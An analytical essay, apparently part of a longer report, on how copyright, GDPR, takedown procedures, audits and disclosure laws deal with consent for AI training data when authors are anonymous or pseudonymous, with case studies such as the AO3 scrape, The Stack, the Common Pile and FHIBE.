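Other authors lost their names against their wishes. The photographer Olivier Jobard put a name in every file, but news sites' software removed it. Jobard or the agency can still answer a request, so the difficulty is finding them. Restoring the name would also benefit them.

When a work has many contributors, each can consent for their own part. In a forum thread, each poster owns the copyright in their own post, if it is original enough to be protected. But eight people may have worked on one paragraph of a wiki page, and their parts can't realistically be separated. National laws differ on whether one co-author can license a work alone. In the US, any co-author can generally grant a non-exclusive licence but must share the proceeds, while in Germany all of them normally have to agree.

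It is hard to get consent from everyone who wrote a page. If 20 people wrote it, and a developer has an independent 95% chance of reaching each of them and getting a yes, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Wikipedia avoids this problem by having editors agree, whenever they save a change, to a Creative Commons licence that they cannot later withdraw.

Contributors to open-source software projects who object to AI training can also do little about it. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion among users of the NixOS operating system, one contributor refused consent to the use of their code but could not opt out on the organisation's behalf. Another user asked why anyone would contribute to a project under the MIT licence, which already lets anybody reuse the code.

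### The publisher's role under the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention has had a rule for anonymous and pseudonymous books since 1886. Under Article 15(1) of the current text, published in WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, a person whose name appears on a work in the usual manner is presumed to be its author and can sue, unless someone proves otherwise. A pseudonym has the same effect if it "leaves no doubt as to his identity". A GitHub account that displays its owner's full name might pass this test, but most fan fiction usernames would not.

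Under Article 15(3) of the Berne Convention, the publisher named on an anonymous work, or on a pseudonymous work where the pseudonym leaves the author's identity in doubt, represents the author unless there is proof to the contrary. The publisher may "protect and enforce the author's rights" until the author reveals their identity and establishes their claim to the work.

The article's wording supports a publisher's right to refuse use of a work more clearly than its right to permit use. A publisher that demands the removal of a copy is plainly protecting the author's rights, but the article does not mention granting licences. A publisher that wants to license an anonymous novel to an AI developer should therefore rely on its contract with the novelist.

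The rule was written for publishers of books and fits websites less well:

| What Article 15(3) assumes | Publisher of an anonymous novel | Forum | Site with a reposted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher acting with the author's consent | Yes, under a contract | The author chose to post there, but a host may not count as a publisher | No consent |
| The publisher's name on the work | On the title page | On the web page around the post | On the web page, where it misleads |
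| No proof to the contrary | Usually none | Usually none | The original, if anyone finds it |

Forums have some claim to represent their anonymous members. Authors choose to post there, and the forum may be the only party that anyone can contact. If a forum did represent these members, its robots.txt block would have a better claim to be a legal reservation under EU law, because the forum would be acting for the rightsholders. But forums do not select or edit posts as a publisher does, and they often insist that they are not publishers, to avoid liability for what members write. A forum may also want to sell its members' posts, in which case it can't be relied on to object for them. Its right to sell the posts would have to come from its terms of service, because the presumption doesn't give it that right.

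The argument fails for a repost site because the convention defines published works as those published with their authors' consent, and French law gives the role of speaking for the author to the original publisher. Neither the fan who posted the chess champion's portrait nor the image-sharing site can therefore speak for the photographer.

British law presumes that the publisher named on an anonymous work owned the copyright when the work was published. US law has no equivalent rule, and it allows only someone who holds an exclusive right in a work to sue over it.

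Copyright in anonymous works lasts too long for waiting to be a solution. The Berne Convention protects these works for at least 50 years after someone lawfully makes them available to the public. A story posted anonymously in 2005 stays in copyright until the end of 2055 under this minimum, and until the end of 2075 in the EU, where the term is 70 years.

### What Article 11 of the GDPR does to a request

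Data protection law gives people rights over information about them, regardless of who owns the copyright. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a username is personal data if someone could connect it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Writers can then ask a developer what data it holds about them and demand that the developer delete it.

Article 11 limits these rights when the developer doesn't know who anyone is. It has three parts:

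1. A controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, need not keep or collect extra information about people just to comply with the GDPR, if its purpose doesn't require identifying them. Training a language model does not.
2. If the controller can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible. The rights of access, correction and deletion, among others, then do not apply.
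3. Those rights return if the person supplies additional information that makes identification possible.

The third part does not necessarily require a legal name. Under Recital 57, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, people can identify themselves digitally, such as by logging in with the credentials they use for the controller's online service.

Suppose a fan fiction writer asks two developers to delete all of the writer's work. The first has kept a column of usernames, so it can search for the writer's username and find the stories. The second has deleted that column and can reply that it cannot tell which stories are the writer's. The writer can then send links or passages, and the second developer has to consider whether these are enough to identify the records. A developer that discards authors' names therefore gets fewer requests that it has to act on. This incentive is awkward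 because discarding names is also good practice for privacy.

A GDPR deletion request may also remove only the username and leave the story in the dataset, so the writer would lose the credit. The GDPR protects personal data, and a developer might argue that a story without its username no longer relates to an identifiable person. Copyright would probably give the writer a better basis for having the story itself removed.

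### The Archive of Our Own scrape

In spring 2025 a user called nyuuzyou uploaded about 12.6 million AO3 works to Hugging Face. Nyuuzyou had gone through AO3's work numbers from 1 to 63.2 million and taken what was publicly accessible. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, each record contained the full text, title, tags, publication date and creator's username.

This dataset had better authorship metadata than C4, FineWeb or Dolma, but nobody had asked the writers for consent. The usernames did help them object afterwards. The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* reports that a Tumblr account built a search engine where writers could look up their usernames.

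Both the host and the authors had expressed preferences about access before the upload. AO3 had asked Common Crawl not to crawl the site since December 2022, according to *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* by the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the non-profit that runs AO3. Writers could also restrict their stories to logged-in members, and the scrape reportedly took only unrestricted works.

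To get a copy removed from a US host, an owner sends a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OTW's *DMCA Policy* lists what OTW requires when it receives such notices itself, following the statute:

- a physical or electronic signature
- contact information
- the copyrighted work and the address of the infringing copy
- a statement of good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use
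- a statement that the information is accurate, and one under penalty of perjury that the sender may act for the owner

The list of what a takedown notice must contain does not include a legal name. Hugging Face's staff seem to have taken a similar view when Moemu complained about another dataset under that username in *Legal issue(s)*. The staff asked only for the missing statement about accuracy and authority, and acknowledged the request once Moemu had added it. But a pseudonymous writer still has to give the host a way to make contact, and Hugging Face keeps the notices it has received in a public folder, *takedown-notices*.

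Artfol, an art-sharing site that nyuuzyou had also scraped, suggested that its members email the uploader first and send a formal notice only if the uploader did not respond. *How to Request a Takedown of Your Artwork from HuggingFace* (2025) offered templates that artists could sign with the handle they posted under, and a button that exported a list of their links to email to the uploader. The main template was labeled an official DMCA notification but lacked the perjury statement, so a strict host could have rejected it. Even so, by 21 April the uploader was removing the records of artists who had filed reports, and Hugging Face disabled the whole Artfol dataset the next day.

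The same thing happened to the AO3 dataset. *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-run wiki Fanlore, reports that one Hugging Face user objected that OTW did not own the stories and so had no right to send notices. The user was right that OTW does not own the stories, but US law also accepts notices from agents, so OTW needed authorization from only some of the authors. If US law had a rule like Article 15(3) and AO3 counted as a publisher, OTW could have represented all the pseudonymous authors.

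Anonymity is harder to keep if the uploader files a counter-notice. The claimant then has 14 US business days to start legal action, or Hugging Face may restore the content, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A US court normally expects plaintiffs to sue under their own names. Fanlore records that nyuuzyou filed a counter-notice and had heard nothing a week later. Hugging Face's page for the dataset still describes it as disabled.

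The notices had less effect elsewhere. By 23 April nyuuzyou had uploaded the datasets to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal site based in Russia. ModelScope removed them within hours, but they stayed online on the Russian site. Some fans suggested reporting the hosts to the Chinese and Russian governments because the stories contained LGBTQ content. That would have drawn officials' attention to a file listing the writers' usernames.

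### "Am I in The Stack"

BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built its opt-out around usernames from the start. Its dataset, The Stack, contains source code from public GitHub repositories. A developer who wants to leave follows these steps:

1. They enter a GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which shows the repositories that the dataset holds under that name.
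2. They follow a link that opens a request on BigCode's GitHub page.
3. BigCode leaves the code out of future versions.

Developers must log in to GitHub to open an opt-out request, and the request shows their username. BigCode can therefore see that it came from the account concerned without learning who the developer is. But the request is public, so anyone can see which accounts have objected.

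Few developers used The Stack's opt-out process before the second version of the dataset. Lozhkov and colleagues (2024) reported in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that after the deadline of 20 November 2023 they removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This was roughly one in 67,000 of the dataset's approximately 104 million repositories. Public requests later passed 1,700. According to one complaint, nearly all remained marked as open, which makes it hard to tell from the list which ones BigCode has acted on.

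These numbers show that a large project can run an opt-out without asking for names. They do not measure how many developers objected, since many may never have heard of the tool.

BigCode planned to release an updated dataset every three months, depending on how many opt-out requests came in, according to The Turing Way's *bigcode casestudy*, but earlier versions may survive on other people's computers. The opt-out tool looks up code by account, so it may miss copies of a developer's files in someone else's repository. The dataset's second version comes from the Software Heritage archive and may include repositories that are no longer on GitHub. A developer who has closed their account cannot log in to object, and GitHub eventually lets someone else take the username.

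### Proving control of an account

People can prove that they control the account that posted a work without disclosing their names. They can log in, reply from a registered email address or place an agreed phrase on the account's profile. An opt-out scheme rarely needs more information than this. A signed file can require more, which is why Bitkom warned that pseudonymous creators could lose privacy.

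Controlling an account does not prove authorship. A fan who posts a photographer's portrait of a champion can log in to that account without having taken the picture. A login is enough to refuse consent, but granting a licence requires better evidence of authorship. Payment requires a bank account, which could belong to an intermediary that keeps the author's name confidential.

The method also depends on the platform, as AO3's writers found when the site shut down on 29 October 2026 after a security incident. Within days, a site called ao3.life was offering copies of AO3's stories and selling AI-narrated audiobooks of them. Cole reports that the operator promised authors 91% of the profits and would hold the money until they collected it. To prove authorship, writers had to leave a note on their AO3 profile, which nobody could reach. The operator nonetheless handled more than 2,000 takedown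 requests in about a day, then closed the site. In *An apology from Ganesh*, the operator said that people making these requests had not been asked for personal data.

Some of the stories were unpublished drafts, which Ganesh thought came from publicly shared drives and documents. A note on an AO3 profile would be weaker evidence for a draft never posted there. AO3 was making a limited return by mid-November, according to ABC News' *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (2026).

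### Finding the person behind the account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed, using only publicly available models, that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, or to each other, at a scale and success rate that older methods could not match. The researchers advise people who post under a lasting username to assume that others can make these links. They doubt that AI companies can block such use, because each step looks harmless by itself.

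Cheap tools that can identify anonymous writers weaken the legal position of a developer who relies on Article 11 of the GDPR and claims it cannot identify anybody. The developer can still answer that it has no duty to acquire more information merely to comply, and that running such a tool would intrude on the writers far more than leaving a request unanswered would.

The same tools could in principle help developers to ask for permission. A developer might trace the authors of unsigned works and write to them. But it cannot know which authors chose to be anonymous until it has identified them. Suppose 1,000 unsigned stories include 800 by authors who wanted to stay hidden and 200 whose names a careless repost removed. A tool that correctly names 60% of authors, and wrongly names another 5%, would have these results:

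| | Chose anonymity (800) | Lost their names (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly named | 480 | 120 |
| Wrongly named | 40 | 10 |
| Not named | 280 | 70 |

With these invented figures, four authors would lose their anonymity for each one whose missing name was restored. The 50 wrong matches could also do harm if someone received a letter about explicit fiction they had not written.

The case against tracing anonymous authors to ask their permission is stronger than the case for it. An author who learns that a company has worked out their identity has already lost the anonymity they wanted, even if the company then accepts a refusal. German copyright law also lets authors decide whether their work carries a name, so a developer that publishes a recovered name could infringe the right it was trying to respect. The argument for tracing is that the alternative is often use without permission, and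 some authors would rather receive a private enquiry than have no say.

Developers can reach many pseudonymous authors without tracing them. A platform can ask its account holders for consent and pass on only their answers, and a dataset builder can publish a search tool, as BigCode did. Such a tool needs a column of usernames, but that column also groups each writer's work together, which makes the writer easier to trace. Developers can compromise by keeping the usernames in a separate index for handling requests and leaving them out of the copies that other people download.

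None of this applies to whoever wrote an orphaned story or posted without an account. Unless they come forward, a developer who requires permission has to leave their work out.

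## What a consent audit can show when sources are anonymous

A consent audit checks, from records or from a sample, whether a developer had permission for the items in a dataset. The result depends on whether the auditor takes permission to mean that the crawler obeyed the rules it encountered, that every item has a valid licence, or that every author agreed. Missing names barely affect a check of the crawler, but they make licences harder to verify and usually leave the auditor with no author to ask.

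### Three claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence that settles it | Does the evidence survive the loss of names? |
|---|---|---|
| The collector obeyed the signals present at the time | Crawl logs, dated copies of robots.txt, labels in the files as downloaded | Yes |
| Each item has a valid licence | The licence, its date, and proof that whoever granted it held the rights | Partly, because proof of ownership usually needs a name |
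| Each author agreed | A signed form or a reply from the author | No, unless the collector kept contact details separately |

The fan's scan of the chess champion's portrait has a URL and a collection date, so an auditor can look up the host's robots.txt rules for that day. This is often possible years later because Common Crawl keeps the robots.txt files its crawler fetches. The current file is not enough, because the site may have changed its rules since the crawl, as Lee and colleagues suspected for CommonPool.

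The auditor also has to decide whose downloads to check, because Common Crawl, CommonPool's builders and each later user downloaded files separately. A developer can therefore fail the check on files that Common Crawl collected properly.

To verify a licence, the auditor needs the terms that applied on the day of collection, because owners sometimes change them, and evidence that the person who chose them had the right to license the work. A Creative Commons mark next to a fan's scan of someone else's work meets only the first requirement.

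An author may not be the rightsholder, so an audit report should state whose agreement the auditor asked for.

Confirming one claim is little evidence for the others. The fan's scan may pass the check on signals even though the agency objects to training. A blogger may have agreed in writing to be included in a dataset whose crawler ignored a block set by the blog's host. A developer that has checked only robots.txt can say that it obeyed robots.txt, but not that it had consent.

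### Why a sample gives such a wide range

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 items at random from a scraped dataset and tries to reach the author of each one. For 200 items, an author answers. Eighty of these authors say they had agreed to the use, and 120 say they had not. Nobody answers for the other 800 items.

- If none of the 800 agreed, the consent rate is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%.
- If all of the 800 agreed, it is (80 + 800) ÷ 1,000 = 88%.

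The true rate in the sample lies between these figures. More generally, if a share *r* of items gets an answer and a share *a* of those answers is yes, the rate lies between *r* × *a* and *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*). The width of the range is 1 − *r*, the share with no answer. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990 for surveys and other studies with missing data.

A larger sample does not help much. The table assumes that the same proportions answer and agree at every sample size, and the last column adds the usual 95% margin for sampling error at both ends.

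| Items sampled | Answers | Agreed | Range | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 8% to 88% | 6.3% to 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 8% to 88% | 7.5% to 88.6% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8% to 88% | 7.8% to 88.2% |

A hundred times as much work narrows the range from about 84 percentage points to about 80. Getting more answers from the original sample would narrow it more. If reminders and better searches raised the number of answers from 200 to 400, the gap would fall to 60 points. But at four hours per search, the time Stratton needed for books, looking for the other 800 authors would take 3,200 hours, and many of the 800 items may never have had a named author.

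The 120 refusals disprove the claim that every author agreed, whatever the authors who didn't answer think, and a single refusal would have been enough. If all 200 authors who answered had agreed, the claim would still be unproven, because the share of sampled authors who agreed could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

Some answers may also come from people who did not create the work. If 20 of the 80 who agreed had only reposted someone else's work, those items would count as unknown, and the range would widen to between 6% and 88%.

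### Assumptions that would narrow the range

An auditor who wants a single figure has to assume something about the 800 items with no answer.

| Assumption about the silent authors | Consent rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 88% |
| They agreed as often as those who answered | 40% |
| They agreed as often as those who answered for the same kind of material | 22% |
| Between 20% and 60% of them agreed | 24% to 56% |
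| Silence means refusal | 8% |
| Silence means agreement | 88% |

The 40% applies only to the authors who answered. Reporting it as "40% of the authors we contacted" would be careless, because that assumes the silent authors resemble those who answered, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Authors whom an auditor can reach are more likely to be professionals with a publisher, a website or an agency. They may agree more often because they want to be paid, or less often because training threatens their income. Some silent authors left their names off on purpose, as many fan fiction writers do, and others posted a comment years ago and have forgotten it.

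Estimating consent separately for each type of item seems more careful. Suppose that 300 of the items are news articles and 700 are forum posts. For the articles, 150 authors answered and 75 agreed. For the posts, 50 answered and 5 agreed. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%, a little over half of the simple estimate. But the figure for 700 posts depends on 50 authors who were willing to identify themselves, and their views about training may differ from those of authors who stayed anonymous.

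Narrowing a range such as 20% to 60% requires evidence from outside the audit. Surveys are the obvious source, but they reach only people who can be found and who choose to take part. Nearly all the artists whom Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed wanted to deter AI crawlers, but that is weak evidence of what people who write product reviews want.

Opt-in rules treat silence as refusal and opt-out rules treat it as agreement, and choosing between them is a legal decision. Either choice gives an exact number, but that number reflects the rule as much as the authors.

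A developer's own records may be more useful than any of these assumptions. If "agreed" means saying yes to a direct request from the developer, and the developer asked nobody, the rate is zero and the auditor needs no sample. The range is wide only because authors can also agree in ways the dataset doesn't record, such as putting an open licence on the original page or ticking a box on a platform. The auditor should therefore ask authors whether they had agreed before the collection and, separately, whether they would agree now.

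### Open licences and the people who apply them

Some dataset builders avoid the problem by collecting only material whose licence they can check. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe their eight-terabyte collection as the largest dataset built only from openly licensed and public-domain text. It draws on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, government documents, old books, wikis and computer code. They excluded material under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

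The main concern in The Common Pile v0.1 was "license laundering", in which somebody redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. The paper therefore accepted a source only if its team was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. It rejected several well-known collections on this basis, including YouTube-Commons. It also ignored the licences on whole corpora such as Dolma and FineWeb, because those licences come from the compilers.

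For web pages, the team worked in two stages:

1. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons mark. This produced many false matches, since a page may carry the mark for one borrowed picture while the article itself is under ordinary copyright.
2. People then examined the 1,000 domains that had supplied the most text, and kept only those on which everything was under a Creative Commons licence.

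For YouTube, the team similarly chose more than 2,000 channels that publish their own openly licensed material, rather than trusting the licence on each video. They transcribed over 1.1 million videos from these channels. With both methods, a person checks each source instead of each author, which can be done in a reasonable time.

The Common Pile nonetheless contains a good deal of text by people known only by a username. It includes Stack Exchange posts, comments on open-source GitHub projects, and chat logs from the Ubuntu software community going back to 2004. Each of these sites has a rule that puts every contribution under an open licence or in the public domain, so an item can be licensed even if nobody knows who wrote it. The rule fails for text that a contributor pasted from elsewhere.

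Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find every laundered work, that owners may have changed their licences since the data were collected in late 2024, and that a public-domain report may quote a book still in copyright. They also accept that an author who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. An audit of the Common Pile could therefore support the claim about licences fairly well, but it could support the claim that each author agreed only in the sense that the author accepted any use. The auditor would have to work from the raw release, because the team removed licence statements, along with page numbers and other repeated text, before training its own models.

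Those models, with 7 billion parameters each, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. They did worse on a test of common sense that depends heavily on personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has little of this material, much of which comes from authors nobody can trace.

### Copyrighted music behind openly licensed sound

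As with the filmed school concert, an uploader may own a recording without owning the music on it. Stability AI had to deal with this when it trained an open model for generating sound. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, explain how they screened recordings from Freesound, a site for sharing sound clips:

1. A tagging program looked for recordings with at least 30 seconds of music. The team set its threshold low enough to catch every track in a set of known music.
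2. A content-detection company compared those recordings with copyrighted music.
3. The team deleted the matches, most of which were field recordings with music in the background.

The researchers checked the Free Music Archive, which contains only music, by searching a large database of copyrighted works for matching track details and having people review the possible matches. The final set had 486,492 recordings, about 7,300 hours, and all but 13,874 of the recordings came from Freesound.

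The Freesound check compares the sound itself, so it works without names. But it can find only music that the detection company knows about, so it would miss a song by an unsigned band. It would also miss 20 seconds of a famous song, because the tagging program ignored passages that short. The screening therefore removes the cases most likely to lead to a lawsuit but does not help obscure musicians.

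The team also found 3,693 repeated recordings in the Freesound material while testing whether the model copied its training data. An auditor could compare the accounts and licences attached to such repeats, because if two strangers both claim to have made the same recording, at least one of them is wrong.

The model was good at sound effects but worse at music than Stability AI's commercial models. The team had expected its choice of data to limit the model's music. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) reuses the screened Freesound recordings and adds licensed audio from AudioSparx, a stock music library.

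### A certificate for licensed models

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by Ed Newton-Rex, certifies generative AI models whose developers had permission for their training data. It started in January 2024 with nine companies. It does not accept a claim of fair use in place of a licence. For its *Licensed Model Certification*, all training data must be supplied for training under a contract with someone who holds the necessary rights, be available under a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of what went into each model.

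The applicant describes all this in writing, and Fairly Trained reviews the description and may ask for more. It repeats the evaluation every year and expects companies to report any later change in their practices. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, while the smallest companies pay $150 and $500. At the $100 per search estimated earlier, the largest first-year fee would cover 65 single-owner searches, so the certificate has to depend on honest paperwork rather than independent tracing of works.

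The certificate also concerns licences and does not guarantee that individual authors consented. A licence from a record label or a picture library counts as consent, even if the musicians or photographers did not know about the deal. Fairly Trained's *FAQs* defend this as a first step that separates developers who license data from those who scrape it, and acknowledge that creators disagree about whether a company can consent for them. A developer who trained on an ordinary web-scraped dataset could not qualify, because no contract or licence covers most of the items.

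### Consent recorded from the start

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from photographs of people whose consent it can show. The benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups, and it is far too small to train a large model. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews et al., 2025) describes how the images were collected.

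Every person deliberately pictured in the images signed a consent form written to comply with the GDPR, and each image came with a signed copyright agreement. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to remove their images and, where possible, replace them with similar ones. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, stripped the Exif data, and replaced identities with codes.

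FHIBE's published files contain no names, but the people who consented can still be identified from consent records that are not public. An outside auditor would need access to those records. Missing names in a dataset therefore do not by themselves prevent an audit if the collector knew the people. Web scraping produces no such records because the collector never deals with the people whose data it gathers.

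Good records were expensive. Sony bought 28,703 images from three suppliers for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, lawyers and a data platform. That is about $74 for each of the 10,318 images it published, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At $10.75 each, a billion images would cost $10.75 billion before any checks. Pictures without people are cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite a cost of $1.08 each for the 61,940 images in the GeoDE dataset.

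Even with this process, the team discarded 5,855 images, one in five of those delivered, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 because the submitter might not have been the person pictured. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have tempted some participants to submit photographs they had found online.

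A specialist estimated how many such cases remained by manually searching the web for pictures of 400 participants chosen at random from 2,017. The search found 14 of them, or 3.5% (±1.7 points). Sony removed these 14 but did not repeat the slow search for everyone else, so about 55 more participants in the published set could probably be found online. They may still be legitimate, because people can submit photographs that they have also posted themselves.

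This measured rate is the most useful part of the project for other auditors. The wrong person can sign a form or reply to an auditor, and a thorough search on a small random sample shows roughly how often this happens. The same method would work on the Common Pile's domains or Fairly Trained's suppliers.

### What disclosure laws ask for

Few developers volunteer this kind of information. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that a company may raise its risk of being sued by describing its training data, and suggest that authorities could offer legal protection to organisations that disclose. Lawmakers have instead begun to make some disclosure compulsory.

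In the EU, developers summarise their training data using a European Commission template. The template asks for the top 10% of scraped domains, the large public datasets used, the names of the crawlers, the period of collection and a description of what the crawlers collected. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. According to the Commission, its AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

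An auditor can use such a summary to test whether a crawler obeyed a listed site's signals, by comparing the crawler's name and the collection period with archived copies of the site's robots.txt. The test is inconclusive if the site changed its rules during that period, because the summary does not give the date each page was collected. The summary does not help an auditor establish licences or authorship. It also omits nine in ten domains, likely including an illustrator's small portfolio site.

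The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask about their works on particular domains. This helps a newspaper, which knows its own domain, but a picture agency cannot ask about a fan's scan of its photo unless it already knows where the fan posted it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary has to include:

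- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the approximate number and the types of data points
- whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them

The law requires developers to disclose who owns the datasets, but not who owns the works inside them. A developer can comply by stating that its data came from public web pages and includes some copyrighted works. The EU summary at least names domains that an auditor can look up, but neither law requires a list of works or authors.

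### Presuming that a work was used

Authors who suspect a developer of using their work also have to prove that it was in the training data, which Like Company could not do in its case against Google. Some European lawmakers want to reverse this burden. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament* (2026).

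The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers publish an itemised list of every copyrighted work they use. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the disputed work unless it showed otherwise. If the rightsholder won, the developer would pay reasonable legal costs.

Missing metadata makes the itemised list harder to compile. A developer can list the address and fingerprint of each file, for instance as an ISCC code, but not the titles and owners of billions of items that arrived without them. If a list of addresses did not count as complete, the presumption would apply to almost every developer that scrapes the web. In its reply to Parliament, the Commission did not take up the presumption. It said only that it would explore further ways to help rightsholders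 obtain the information they need.

France has gone further towards a law. The Senate unanimously passed a bill by Senator Laure Darcos on 8 April 2026, according to La Semaine Juridique's editorial *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), which supports the bill, arguing that secrecy about training data deprives rightsholders of any effective remedy. Under Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The rule would also apply to cases already under way.

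The deputy Éric Bothorel tried to narrow the Darcos bill in committee. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted developers that meet the EU's transparency duties, but the committee rejected it. *Amendement N°AC8* (Bothorel, 2026) would have limited the presumption to works whose owners had opted out beforehand, which would have brought back every difficulty of attaching an opt-out to a copy. According to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026), the committee left the bill unchanged in June but voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day the National Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports.

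Developers have strongly opposed the bill. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, argues that it would harm France's technological independence, competitiveness and defence, and would prefer a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of another site's report. The industry has also warned that some models could disappear from France but gave no examples, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026). The objection that matters most for an audit is in Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), which argues that the bill requires an impossible proof of a negative and would multiply lawsuits.

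Whether the proof is impossible depends on what the developer kept. The claimant brings the work to court, so the developer needs no author names and can search its training data for that text or picture. Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer used a work, and the search would find 95% of the works that are really there. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

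(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 7%.

That should be enough to rebut the presumption. For a short poem or a cropped picture, a search might find only half of the copies, and an empty result would leave the chance at 43%. A developer that has deleted its data, or never recorded which datasets it used, has nothing to search. The objection is therefore strong for short works and old models, and weaker for a developer that can still archive everything it trains on.

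Under a presumption of use, claimants would not have to prove what is in a dataset, but they would still have to prove that the work is theirs. The picture agency could do this with its contract, but a fan fiction writer who has orphaned a story might not be able to.
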